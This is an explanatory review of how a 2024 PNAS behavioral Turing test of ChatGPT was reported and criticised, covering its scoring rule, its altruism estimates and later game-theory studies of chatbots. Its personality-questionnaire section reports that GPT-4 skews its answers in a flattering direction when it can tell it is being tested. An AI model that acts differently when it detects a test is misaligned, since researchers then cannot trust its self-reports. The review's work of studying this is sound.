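# Reception and critiques of Qiaozhu Mei's behavioral Turing test of chatbots

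## What the study did and how it was reported

In the Turing test, proposed by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, a judge questions a machine and a person through typed conversation, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. In February 2024 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a behavioral Turing test, which compares choices rather than conversation. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, had OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT play short games about money and checked whether its choices differed statistically from those of randomly drawn people. GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, passed. Where the chatbots departed from typical human choices, they tended to be more generous and cooperative, and most headlines were about this finding.

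Qiaozhu Mei, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, led the study. Yutong Xie worked with Mei at the university's School of Information. Matthew O. Jackson is an economist at Stanford. Walter Yuan works for MobLab, a company in Pasadena, California, that runs economics games for classrooms and supplied the study's data on human players.

### Two models, a questionnaire and six games

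Mei, Xie and colleagues describe their full method in *A Turing Test* (2023), the preprint of the same paper. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo as it stood on March 1, 2023 and GPT-4 as it stood on March 14, both through OpenAI's API with default settings. They called the older model "ChatGPT-3", which later caused some confusion. They also tested the free and paid web versions of ChatGPT as a side comparison.

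Each model rated 50 statements, such as "I am the life of the party", from one to five on a personality questionnaire. The questionnaire measures the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models sometimes refused to answer. GPT-3.5 gave an unusable reply about 30% of the time on the conscientiousness items, and the researchers repeated each question until they had 30 valid answers.

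The rest of the test consisted of six economic games, short experiments with fixed rules and payoffs that behavioral economists use to measure traits such as generosity and trust. Most are decades old, but the bomb risk game dates from 2013.

- **Dictator game.** One player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say.
- **Ultimatum game.** One player proposes a split of $100 and the other can refuse it, in which case neither gets anything.
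- **Trust game.** An investor sends any part of $100 to a banker. The sum triples on the way, and the banker decides how much to send back.
- **Public goods game.** Four players each hold $20 and pay what they like into a common pot. Every player then receives half of the pot's total, so a player does best by paying nothing while the others pay.
- **Bomb risk game.** A single player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box earns a reward, but one of them hides a bomb that wipes out the winnings.
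- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Over five rounds, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Both get $400 if they cooperate and $300 if they defect. If only one defects, that player takes $700 and the other gets nothing.

The ultimatum and trust games have two roles each, which makes eight roles in all. Each model played each role in 30 separate sessions, with more for the bomb risk game (80 valid answers) and the prisoner's dilemma (90). Because chatbots can't be paid, the researchers asked the models what they would do with imaginary money in every game. In the dictator game, for instance, they told the model that it had a partner and $100 to divide, and asked for one specific amount.

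The comparison group had 108,314 people. Of these, 19,719 had taken the personality questionnaire through a public website, and 88,595 had played the games on MobLab's platform between 2015 and 2023. The players were mostly college and high school students. They came from 59 countries, as many later reports mentioned, but the United States accounted for 8,687 of the 15,236 game sessions.

### What the chatbots chose

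GPT-4 passed on average and GPT-3.5 failed, under a scoring rule that favors choices common among people. GPT-4 did about as well as a randomly drawn person, or better, in six of the eight roles. One exception was the investor role in the trust game, where GPT-4 generally sent half its money, while people tended to send much more or much less.

The other was the prisoner's dilemma, where the gap was wide. GPT-4 cooperated in the opening round 91.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 76.7%, compared with 45.1% for people. The supporting material also gives a separate count for the five-round matches, 29 of 30 for GPT-4 and 21 of 30 for GPT-3.5. When its partner defected in the first round, GPT-4 retaliated, and every session that had cooperated switched to defection in the second. By the third round, 25 of the 30 sessions were cooperating again, even against a partner who kept defecting.

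As dictator, GPT-4 gave away exactly $50 in every session, while people gave about $26 on average and GPT-3.5 about $35. As banker in the trust game, with $150 in hand after a $50 investment, GPT-4 sent back about $89 on average, compared with about $59 for people and $112.50 for GPT-3.5. A sizeable share of people gave nothing as dictator, as banker or in the public goods game, but both chatbots always gave something.

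Not every result suggested kindness. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 mostly gave either $1, which maximizes income, or $50, the fair split, as the lowest offer it would accept. In the bomb risk game, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both most often opened 50 boxes, which maximizes expected winnings and is also the most common choice among people. On the questionnaire, GPT-4 scored as more agreeable than only 32% of people, and GPT-3.5 than only 17%.

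Mei and colleagues ended their discussion with the study's limits. Their human players were students, so they wanted a broader reference population. The games were prominent, but a fuller test could include more of them and match them to the tasks people give to AI. The chatbots were versions from one point in a rapidly changing technology, and the results "should not be taken as broadly representative." They offered the work as an illustration of a way of testing. Their own side comparison gives some support to their caution about versions. As investor in the trust game, the paid web version most often sent $10, while the GPT-4 version they tested most often sent $50.

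They also worried that the variety of strategies in use could shrink if chatbots take on many decisions. One model playing the same game 30 times varies far less than a population does. The same might be true of a single person, but a single person does not deal with millions of others.

### From the preprint to the press

The enthusiasm in the coverage began with the authors. In the same discussion, they called AI and human behavior "remarkably similar", said the chatbots departed from human behavior "in a positive direction", and suggested using them in negotiation, dispute resolution and caregiving. They also wrote that such systems may fulfill the dream of an AI that is "more human than human", a phrase others quoted.

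In an early notice of the preprint, in January 2024, the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract under the headline *Are chatbots better than we are?*, adding only "Maybe so." The abstract includes the Turing test pass, the chatbots' generosity and the comparison with tens of thousands of people, but none of the study's limits.

Both universities issued releases for the journal version. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), Mei called the results "more optimistic than concerning" and thought they should raise people's trust in AI for certain tasks. Mei also cautioned that because ChatGPT's preferences span a much narrower range than people's, it has limitations in product design, policymaking and education, where the diversity of human preferences matters. The release does not mention the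 student sample, and Mei described the players as "a diverse population".

The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, part of Jackson's university, chose a bolder headline, *Study finds ChatGPT's latest bot behaves like humans, only better*, but its release kept more of the caveats than any other account. It reported the older model's failure, the low agreeableness and the possible loss of diversity, and it noted in the acknowledgements that most of the participants were students. Jackson also warned that it was "not clear from this simple suite of experiments how stable the behaviors" would be, or how the bots would act elsewhere. The release misinterpreted the paper's label for the older model. It described "version 3" as the free chatbot of the time and said free users had since moved to version 3.5, but the team had in fact tested GPT-3.5-Turbo.

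In both releases, Mei presented the games as a way to look past a chatbot's words to its decisions, and in Stanford's, Mei spoke of profiling AI "through their actions, not just their words." This overstates the difference, because a model's answer about how it would divide an imaginary $100 is still words. The study did not check whether a model with real money or real authority would do the same. The games did add a set of standard situations in which thousands of people had already made choices.

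PNAS sent journalists its own press release, with no mention of the study's limits. Scimex, a science news portal for the Australian and New Zealand press, published the release under the title *Is ChatGPT a better person than you?* and added a stronger summary, writing that ChatGPT-4 had "aced" the test and "displayed more humanity than some of the humans". The word "humanity" was Scimex's; the study had measured models' stated choices about how much money to share and whether to cooperate.

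The PNAS release and two other summaries misreported how the chatbots responded to being watched. In one variant of the dictator game, the prompt included a game host who hands over the $100. GPT-3.5's average gift rose from about $35 to about $42, a difference that barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), while GPT-4's stayed at $50. Mei and colleagues had already attributed the effect to the chatbots in general in their introduction. The PNAS release stated that "both humans and chatbots" became more generous when told of an observer, although the paper reports this variant only for the chatbots. Scimex then attributed the effect to the version of ChatGPT that had proved indistinguishable from people, but that was GPT-4, whose average gift had not changed. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences combined this variant with a separate one, in which the researchers asked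 the models to explain their choices, as if they were one.

The medical trade publication Medical Forum drew on the same release. Its article *AI builds its bedside manner* called Jackson the lead author and presented sentences from the release, almost word for word, as Jackson's own speech. It also suggested that the findings could be great news for patients, although the study did not involve patients or medical advice.

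Among the news reports, Hedrih (2024), in *ChatGPT exhibits higher altruism and cooperativeness than the average human* on the psychology site PsyPost, described the design most carefully, naming the two models correctly and noting that the game players were mostly students. Hedrih's closing caution goes a little beyond the paper's remark about a snapshot. He cautioned that a chatbot is an artifact whose designers determine its traits, so a different AI, or another version of ChatGPT, could be quite unlike the two models in the study. But Hedrih also wrote that the different versions behaved very similarly and that all were statistically indistinguishable from people, omitting GPT-3.5's failure.

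Ralph Losey, who writes about AI for lawyers, made the most ambitious use of the study. In *New Study Shows AIs are Genuinely Nicer than Most People*, Losey (2024) hoped that the research would counter "widespread fear-mongering" about AI. In the full essay, which the legal technology group EDRM republished, Losey concluded that the new chatbots "will not kill us" and that the study showed they were perfectly suited to negotiation and dispute resolution. The authors had written that AI "may" suit such work. Six games with imaginary stakes offer little evidence about what a capable AI system would do with real power, and the authors did not claim otherwise. Losey quoted the optimistic part of their discussion at length and left out the limits. The essay also named Jackson as lead author and described Yuan as a Michigan doctoral student.

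That last error hid a commercial interest. Yuan's employer, MobLab, published its own account, *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, which promoted the value of data from its platform and stated that GPT-4's performance lined up with human behavior "across all these dimensions". The prisoner's dilemma figures do not fit that description. MobLab reported the tendency to cooperate but mentioned no limitations.

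### The commentary in PNAS

PNAS also published a commentary on the study by Juanjuan Meng, a behavioral economist at Peking University. The Santa Fe Institute, where Jackson is an external professor, linked to the commentary from its own short notice of the study. In *AI emerges as the frontier in behavioral science*, Meng (2024) treated the study as the start of a research field. According to the abstract, Meng sees the two models as having distinct preferences and behaviors, and calls for a comprehensive framework for assessing AI behavior and for work on engineering that behavior. The abstract also notes that AI could help correct people's biases and promote equality, but could also bring algorithmic bias and cognitive decline. Meng raises no objection to the test itself in the abstract.

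The submission details that Losey reproduced list Meng among the paper's three reviewers. Meng called the new field "AI Behavioral Science", the name Mei had used in Michigan's release less than two weeks earlier. An August 2025 paper with the same title (Jackson, Mei and colleagues, 2025) had 19 authors, including Meng and all four from the original study. Such shared interests are common in a young field and do not make the commentary wrong, but they do make it weak evidence of how researchers outside the project judged the test.

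## What it means to be indistinguishable from a human

Researchers outside the project have since criticized the test, starting with its scoring. Mei and colleagues wrote that an AI passes if its answers "cannot be statistically distinguished from randomly selected human responses", but the rule they applied measures only how typical each answer is.

### How the test keeps score

For each role in each game, the researchers randomly drew one choice made by the chatbot and one made by a person. The choice that was more common among people counted as more human. The chatbot won if its choice was more common, lost if it was less common, and tied if the two were equally common, which usually meant they were the same choice. The researchers made 10,000 such draws and, as a benchmark, also matched people against people.

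| Average over the eight roles | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly drawn person | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |

GPT-4 passed because it won more often than a person would. This fits poorly with the definition of being indistinguishable from a human, since a player who reliably beats people at seeming typical is measurably different from them.

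Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) write the rule as a formula in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*. In it, p is the share of people who choose an option, and q is the share of the machine's answers that fall on that option. To get the machine's win rate, they take every pair in which the machine's option is more common among people than the person's option, multiply q for the machine's option by p for the person's option, and add up the products.

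The prisoner's dilemma has only two options, so its result is easy to work out by hand. In the first round, 45.12% of people cooperated and 54.88% defected, so defection counts as the more human choice. GPT-4 cooperated 91.67% of the time. It won a comparison only when it defected and the person cooperated, which has a probability of 0.0833 × 0.4512, or 3.8%. It lost when it cooperated and the person defected, which has a probability of 0.9167 × 0.5488, or 50.3%. The remaining 45.9% were ties.

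GPT-4 lost this heavily only because a slim majority of the people did not cooperate. If 51% of them had cooperated, cooperation would have counted as the more human choice, and the same answers from GPT-4 would have won 44.9% of the draws and lost 4.2%. The rule depends only on which choice is more common, not on the size of the majority. The sample was made up mostly of students, and a different group of players could plausibly have reversed the result.

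A deeper problem is that the rule can rank a machine that always makes the most common choice above one that copies the population perfectly, even though no population behaves like the first machine. Suppose that 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A machine that always chooses A ties with half of the people and beats the other half, so it never loses. A machine that chooses A, B and C in the same proportions as people do wins 31% of its comparisons and loses 31%. The rule also penalizes real people with unusual tastes, since someone who chooses C never wins a comparison and loses 80% of them.

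GPT-4 came close to the crude machine in one role, as proposer in the ultimatum game. It offered $50 every time, winning 66.1% of the draws, tying 33.9% and losing none. Its equal splits in the dictator game lost about a third of the draws, so people must have given some other amount more often.

The economist Annie Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, warned that a machine does best on the test by always making the modal choice, the one most people make. Saxena and colleagues showed how much this matters for newer systems by rerunning seven of the eight roles, leaving out the prisoner's dilemma, on eight language models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and other families. Several scored above the human benchmark. The team also measured how far each model's distribution of answers was from the human distribution. On that measure, the language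 models did worse than the best "decision models", a newer kind of system that assigns a probability to each option on a list instead of writing out an answer. A leading decision model came closer to the human distribution in 79 of 80 comparisons, even though every language model had a higher win rate.

That result casts some doubt on an earlier rerun of the test. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reported that a GPT model passed in every game, DeepSeek and Qwen models failed one each, and a Llama model failed two. It concluded that more advanced models are capable of human-like behavior. This may be right, but the Llama and Qwen models also gave more scattered answers, which the scoring rule penalizes. The GPT model passed in the dictator game while giving significantly more than people did, so a model can evidently pass even when its average behavior clearly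 differs from people's.

Mei and colleagues acknowledged this problem in a footnote, where they considered a judge who knows the machine's habits as well as people's. This judge would identify the machine that always chooses A, because an A comes from the machine every time but from a person only half the time. They conceded that a machine that always wins or ties under their rule "would always lose" with this judge. The judge would also have picked out GPT-4 by its ultimatum offers, because an offer of exactly $50 was about three times as likely from GPT-4 as from a person. Mei and colleagues kept their rule because Turing's judge has no prior knowledge of the machine. That choice is defensible, but it means the verdict holds only for a judge who has never seen a chatbot play.

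### One person or a population

A related objection is that GPT-4's choices are too uniform to be human. People's choices in these games usually form several peaks, which suggests groups with different habits, while GPT-4's cluster tightly and in two roles never vary. Mei and colleagues replied that the human and chatbot spreads measure different things. Most of the human data consist of one choice per person, so their spread shows how people differ from one another. The chatbot's answers all come from one system, so their spread may resemble that of a single person asked repeatedly. On this view, the difference in spread is not evidence for or against GPT-4 being human-like.

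The reply has some force, since a fair-minded person might well give away $50 thirty times in a row. But the researchers had mostly one choice per person, so they could do little to check how much one person's choices vary. GPT-4 would also be a strange individual in some games. In the ultimatum game, the minimum offer it would accept jumped between $1 and $50 under identical instructions, and even people who waver probably rarely swing that far.

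Liang asked what a language model is supposed to represent when it takes part in an experiment, and distinguished three possibilities: one representative agent, a stand-in for the whole population whose every answer is a fresh draw, or a collection of identities that a prompt can call up. Liang placed the reply from Mei and colleagues under the first. The test result holds under that reading, but it shows only that GPT-4's choices would not look out of place coming from one person, which is also true of the choices a great many people make.

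Mei and his coauthors worry about lost variety. If a million people let GPT-4 make their choice as dictator, every gift would be $50, and the large group who give nothing would disappear. Studying that outcome requires comparing GPT-4 with a population, even if comparing it with one person is reasonable when scoring the test. Most of the uses they proposed, such as customer service and dispute resolution, also require comparison with a population. Their reply therefore answers the objection to the test but does little to support the recommendations they drew from it.

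Being typical is also different from being like a particular person. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), language models imitated a specific person, and human judges picked the answer they thought was real. Five strangers chose the best imitation more often than the person's actual answers, while seven acquaintances chose the actual answers most often. The panels were tiny, but the result fits the distinction. A stranger can only check whether an answer sounds like something a person would say, which is much the same thing the behavioral Turing test checks.

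### Tests with human judges

Mei and colleagues described themselves as "the human interrogators" in their test, but they used a frequency count to decide every draw. In Turing's version, the judge chooses the questions, reacts to the answers and can probe weak ones. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran that version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each round, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person.

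How often judges took a model for the human depended heavily on its instructions. When Jones and Bergen told the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. With a plainer prompt that told them to convince the judge but gave them no character, the figures were 36% and 38%. GPT-4o, which got only the plainer prompt, was taken for the human in 21% of its games, about the same as ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s (23%). In a later experiment with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 played the character and reached 59% and 56%.

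GPT-4 did not need to be told to seem human in the economic games. Mei and colleagues left it in its default role as a helpful assistant. But a chatbot of that period could evidently divide $100 in a typical way and still be easy to recognize in conversation. Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests of older models, one of them on ChatGPT-4, in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

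The judges' behavior also bears on the footnote about a judge who knows the machine's habits. Most judges made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. Real judges therefore use their beliefs about machines, which the scoring rule in the economic games leaves out. Jones and Bergen concluded that their test measures how well a player fits the judge's idea of a human or departs from the judge's idea of an AI, which is how GPT-4.5 could beat real people. The behavioral test replaces the judge's idea with a table of human choices, and GPT-4 could beat people by consistently making common choices.

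Jones and Bergen asked of their own result whether a machine that does better than people is really indistinguishable from them. They answered that people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine can come out ahead just as an especially convincing person might. The same defense works for GPT-4's score of 45.2%, because a person who always made the most common choice would score even higher, but it makes "more human than human" much weaker praise.

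Neither test settles whether a machine is intelligent. Jones and Bergen suggested reading theirs as a test of humanlikeness, and Mei and colleagues said that they had "sidestepped" the question of whether AI can think. The two papers appeared in the same journal two years apart, but Jones and Bergen do not cite the earlier one. They wrote that no system had passed the Turing test before, which implies that GPT-4's result in the games did not count. For that statement they cite, among other sources, *The Turing test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence*, a 2024 essay in *Science* by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. They also cite Mitchell on why a three-party test is likely to be harder than one in which the judge talks to a single partner. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a research center at Cambridge, a more recent *Science* article argues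 that evaluation should move away from asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human.

### The personality questionnaire

The other half of the evidence for human-likeness was the Big Five questionnaire, on which GPT-4 scored fairly near the middle. It scored higher than 53% of people on extraversion, 63% on conscientiousness, 41% on neuroticism and 38% on openness, but its agreeableness was low, as the Stanford release mentioned.

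Models can shift their answers to personality questions toward whatever makes a good impression. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) raised the number of questions per prompt from one to 20, and GPT-4's scores moved in the flattering direction by 1.2 human standard deviations on average, apparently because the model could detect that it was taking a personality test. They listed the study by Mei and colleagues among those this bias may have influenced. The effect there was probably small, because Mei and colleagues put each item in a separate chat without mentioning a personality test, and a strong bias toward flattering answers would hardly have left the model less agreeable than two-thirds of people.

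Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, approached the bias differently, giving nine models invented characters to play and asking them to answer either honestly or in the way that would make the best possible impression. The answers changed a great deal on ordinary rating scales, the kind Mei and colleagues used, but much less when the models had to choose between two equally flattering statements. This shows how easily a model can fake answers on a rating scale when told to, but the study does not measure how much models do so unprompted.

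Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic criticism, which applies however the questions are asked. In *Personality Without Persons?*, they gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits merged almost completely into one. They also found that items written for people, such as those in the original study, do not describe language models adequately. If so, GPT-4's place near the middle of the human distribution describes only its answers to 50 statements, and the finding that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 have "distinct" personalities has little support.

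## Whether the choices show altruism, and whether later models make them

The claim that ChatGPT was more altruistic than people rested partly on averages, such as the $50 gifts, and partly on an estimate of the goal behind the choices. Economists call this kind of estimate revealed preference: they look at what someone chose and work out what that person acts as if they were maximizing. Mei and colleagues assumed that each player maximizes a weighted average of the two players' payoffs:

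*b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff

The own-payoff weight, *b*, is 1 for a purely selfish player and 0 for a purely selfless one. A player with a weight of 0.5 cares only about the players' combined payoff.

### How the estimate works

For each value of *b*, the researchers calculated the best score a player could expect against partners who played like the people in their data. They then measured how far the player's choices fell short of that score, squared the shortfall and averaged it over the games. This average was smallest at 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people. The formula predicted GPT-4's choices best and people's worst.

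Mei and his coauthors wrote only that the chatbots act "as if" they were maximizing the total payoff. A simpler calculation pointed the same way. Paired with randomly drawn people, GPT-4 left its partner better off than a human player would have in all seven cases the researchers compared, and it earned less for itself in all but the ultimatum game.

The contrast between 0.5 and 0.6 is weaker than it looks. In December 2024 the four authors and four colleagues published a follow-up, *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), on chatbots from five companies. It found that *b* = 0.5 again fit every company's flagship model best. But the error for people was 0.04 at *b* = 0.6 and 0.05 at *b* = 0.5, so the two values describe human players almost equally well.

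At *b* = 0.5, the formula also gives a generous dictator the same score as a stingy one. Giving away $50 scores 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50, and giving nothing scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Every other gift also scores 50, so any choice fits perfectly. The same is true for the banker in the trust game, who also divides a fixed sum. Mei and colleagues recognized this weakness and tried a second version, which averages the square roots of the payoffs and squares the result. At *b* = 0.5, an even split then scores 50 and keeping everything scores 25. Under this version, people looked more selfish, and the differences between people, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 grew.

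In the ultimatum game, the best fit was 1.0, or pure selfishness. GPT-4 offered $50 there too, but people often refuse low offers, so an even split also protects the proposer's own income. As responder, GPT-4 was willing to accept $1, which is also consistent with selfishness.

### From generous choices to altruistic preferences

The argument for real altruism is that in several games the chatbots gave up money they could have kept, as someone who cared about the other player would have done. These choices reveal a preference only if the chatbot loses something by giving, its choices fit one goal across games, and they change when the payoffs change in ways that matter to that goal. There must also be no better explanation.

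Nobody paid the chatbots, so GPT-4 lost nothing by giving away $50. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, that each point in their games was worth $0.50, then $50, then $5,000. Its choices stayed the same, as one would expect if the money did not matter to the model. These sums were all imaginary, however, so the test is weak evidence about real stakes.

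The choices do not fit one goal very well either. Money sent in the trust game triples, so an investor who wanted the largest total would send all $100, but GPT-4 usually sent half. It favored half in almost every game, even the bomb risk game, where a player chooses how many boxes to open and has no partner. A habit of picking the middle would produce much the same answers as concern for others. Half is also the fair split in some of these games and the income-maximizing choice in the bomb game, so it is unclear from the data which explanation is right.

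Some later chatbots were more erratic. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often split the money evenly as dictator, but as proposer in the ultimatum game it often offered $90 to $99 out of $100. Xie and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less consistent across games than the human players, even though the human data combined many people's choices.

Lu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the choices follow the payoffs. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, and ran six versions with different payoffs, 50 times each. Among 112 people in an earlier experiment, the share who cooperated as first player ranged from 18% to 43% and tended to rise as cooperation paid better. GPT-4o cooperated 94% to 100% of the time whatever the payoffs.

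Steady cooperation could still come from a strong concern for the other player, but GPT-4o's replies to defection do not fit *b* = 0.5. After the first player defects, cooperating gives the pair 100 points in total in every version, while defecting gives them between 30 and 60, so a player who maximized the total would cooperate. GPT-4o cooperated 2% of the time, which looks more like copying the other player's move. But when the team gave the model the exact instructions that people had read, it kept cooperating even after a defection, so a change of wording was enough to change its apparent goal.

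Even if all of this is true, the estimate can be defended as a way to predict what an AI will do in new settings, which is how Mei and colleagues offered it. Economists describe people in the same way without claiming to know their motives. Lu and colleagues likewise called their own, more detailed formula "a descriptive framework" and did not present its estimates as the system's true internal preferences. In those estimates, GPT-4o had a much stronger aversion than people to coming out ahead (0.61 against 0.24) and a weaker one to falling behind (0.04 against 0.16).

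This is a good defense of the method, but it also implies that such a description is useful only if it predicts. A weight that moves from 0.5 to 1.0 between two games about dividing $100 does not predict very much.

### Where the generosity might come from

The main rival explanation is the way companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce highly rated ones. Raters tend to like answers that sound fair and cooperative, so a chatbot trained this way might offer half of an imaginary $100 because raters approve of that answer.

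Attributing the generous choices to training need not rule out altruism. Parents teach children to share, and few people would call the children's generosity fake for that reason. Whether the choices show altruism depends on whether training produced a lasting concern for the other player's payoff or only a habit of giving approved answers, and the games in the original study cannot separate the two.

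*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 models with and without alignment training. Each version predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds. The versions without it predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the aligned versions predicted better by about four to one. The researchers concluded that alignment shifts models toward how people ought to behave and away from how they do behave when they bluff or retaliate.

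That supports the RLHF explanation only indirectly, since the study measured predictions about people, not the models' own giving. The study also found that training moved predictions in the one-shot games closer to the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that means mutual defection, so this kind of training does not always push toward kindness. A more direct test would have the same model play the dictator game before and after RLHF.

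Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, examined the internal workings of a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. As dictator, it gave away 46.4% of the money on average. They cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel in which people gave about 28% on average, close to the $26 out of $100 in the original study's data. So the chatbots' generosity in this game did not appear only because they were compared with unusually stingy students.

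The team told the model to play a generous person, then a selfish one, and searched its internal activity for features that differed between the two. They then strengthened or weakened these features with no role in the prompt. Pushing the features toward generosity moved the model's gifts toward an even split, and pushing them toward selfishness moved the gifts toward zero. The same adjustment worked in other games. As investor in a trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money, but it sent 43.2% after a push toward generosity and 2.8% after a push toward selfishness. The adjustment hardly changed the model's answers to three reasoning puzzles.

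This is some of the better evidence that generous choices in different games share a cause inside a model, but it does not show that the cause is concern for others. The researchers found the features by asking the model to play a generous or selfish character, so the features may represent the role it is playing.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Even in 2023, GPT-4 was cooperative in only some experiments. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had it play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and called it "particularly unforgiving and selfish". After an opponent defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the opponent cooperated in every later round. In the original study, GPT-4 had usually gone back to cooperating soon after a defection. The two studies differed in payoffs, prompts and number of rounds. Akata and colleagues also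 made GPT-4 more forgiving by telling it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

In the five-company follow-up, cooperation was still the norm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 cooperated in all of their prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o in 94% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 60%. Developers later released reasoning models, which are trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four of them with ordinary models from the same companies, running each game 100 times.

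| Model | Average share given as dictator | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7% | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
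| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 32.1% | 96 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

Li and Shirado concluded that reasoning makes models less cooperative, based partly on tests of GPT-4o alone. It cooperated in 96% of public goods games when it answered at once, but in only 33% when they had it work through 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first decision lowered cooperation by about 58%. These tests isolate the effect of deliberation better than a comparison between two products does, because the model stayed the same.

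Reasoning models also harmed the groups they played in. Over ten rounds of a public goods game, four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o became less cooperative.

However, the table does not show a consistent effect of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 is not a reasoning model, yet it cooperated in only three prisoner's dilemmas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices barely changed when it reasoned. As dictator, every reasoning model still gave away about as much as people typically do, or more. DeepSeek-R1 gave 27.6% but never cooperated in the other two games. Because a model can give without cooperating, a headline that calls a chatbot "altruistic and cooperative" combines two findings, one of which may hold for longer than the other.

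Other experiments from the period also mostly found OpenAI's reasoning models uncooperative. Lu and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated, except when accepting offers in the ultimatum game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a 15-round public goods game in which players could choose to join a group that rewards and punishes its members. The ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, compared with 5.4 for o1-mini, 9.2 for o1-preview and 9.3 to 12.6 for the o3-mini versions. People in an earlier experiment with the same design had contributed 18.3, more than every model except Llama 3.3.

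By late 2026 the link with reasoning looked weaker still. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three newer reasoning models play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 57% of rounds, GPT-5.2 in 54% and Gemini 3 in 52%. The older, non-reasoning models they tested ranged from 43% to 57%. The partner's behavior mattered far more. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one. These results show that a model can reason and still cooperate when cooperation is likely to benefit it. They do not overturn the test on GPT-4o because, as the researchers acknowledge, the generations differ in much more than reasoning.

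### Differences between companies

The widest survey, Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), covers 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. The models behaved similarly in competitive and coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, Affonso cites a meta-analysis in which people cooperated about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

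A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or whether it could reason. Anthropic's four most capable models had rates between 69% and 71.5%, and its cheaper Haiku models around 40%. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate dropped from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 had a rate of 48.4%. Google's rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso suspects that differences in how the companies train their models explain the pattern, but the data cannot confirm this.

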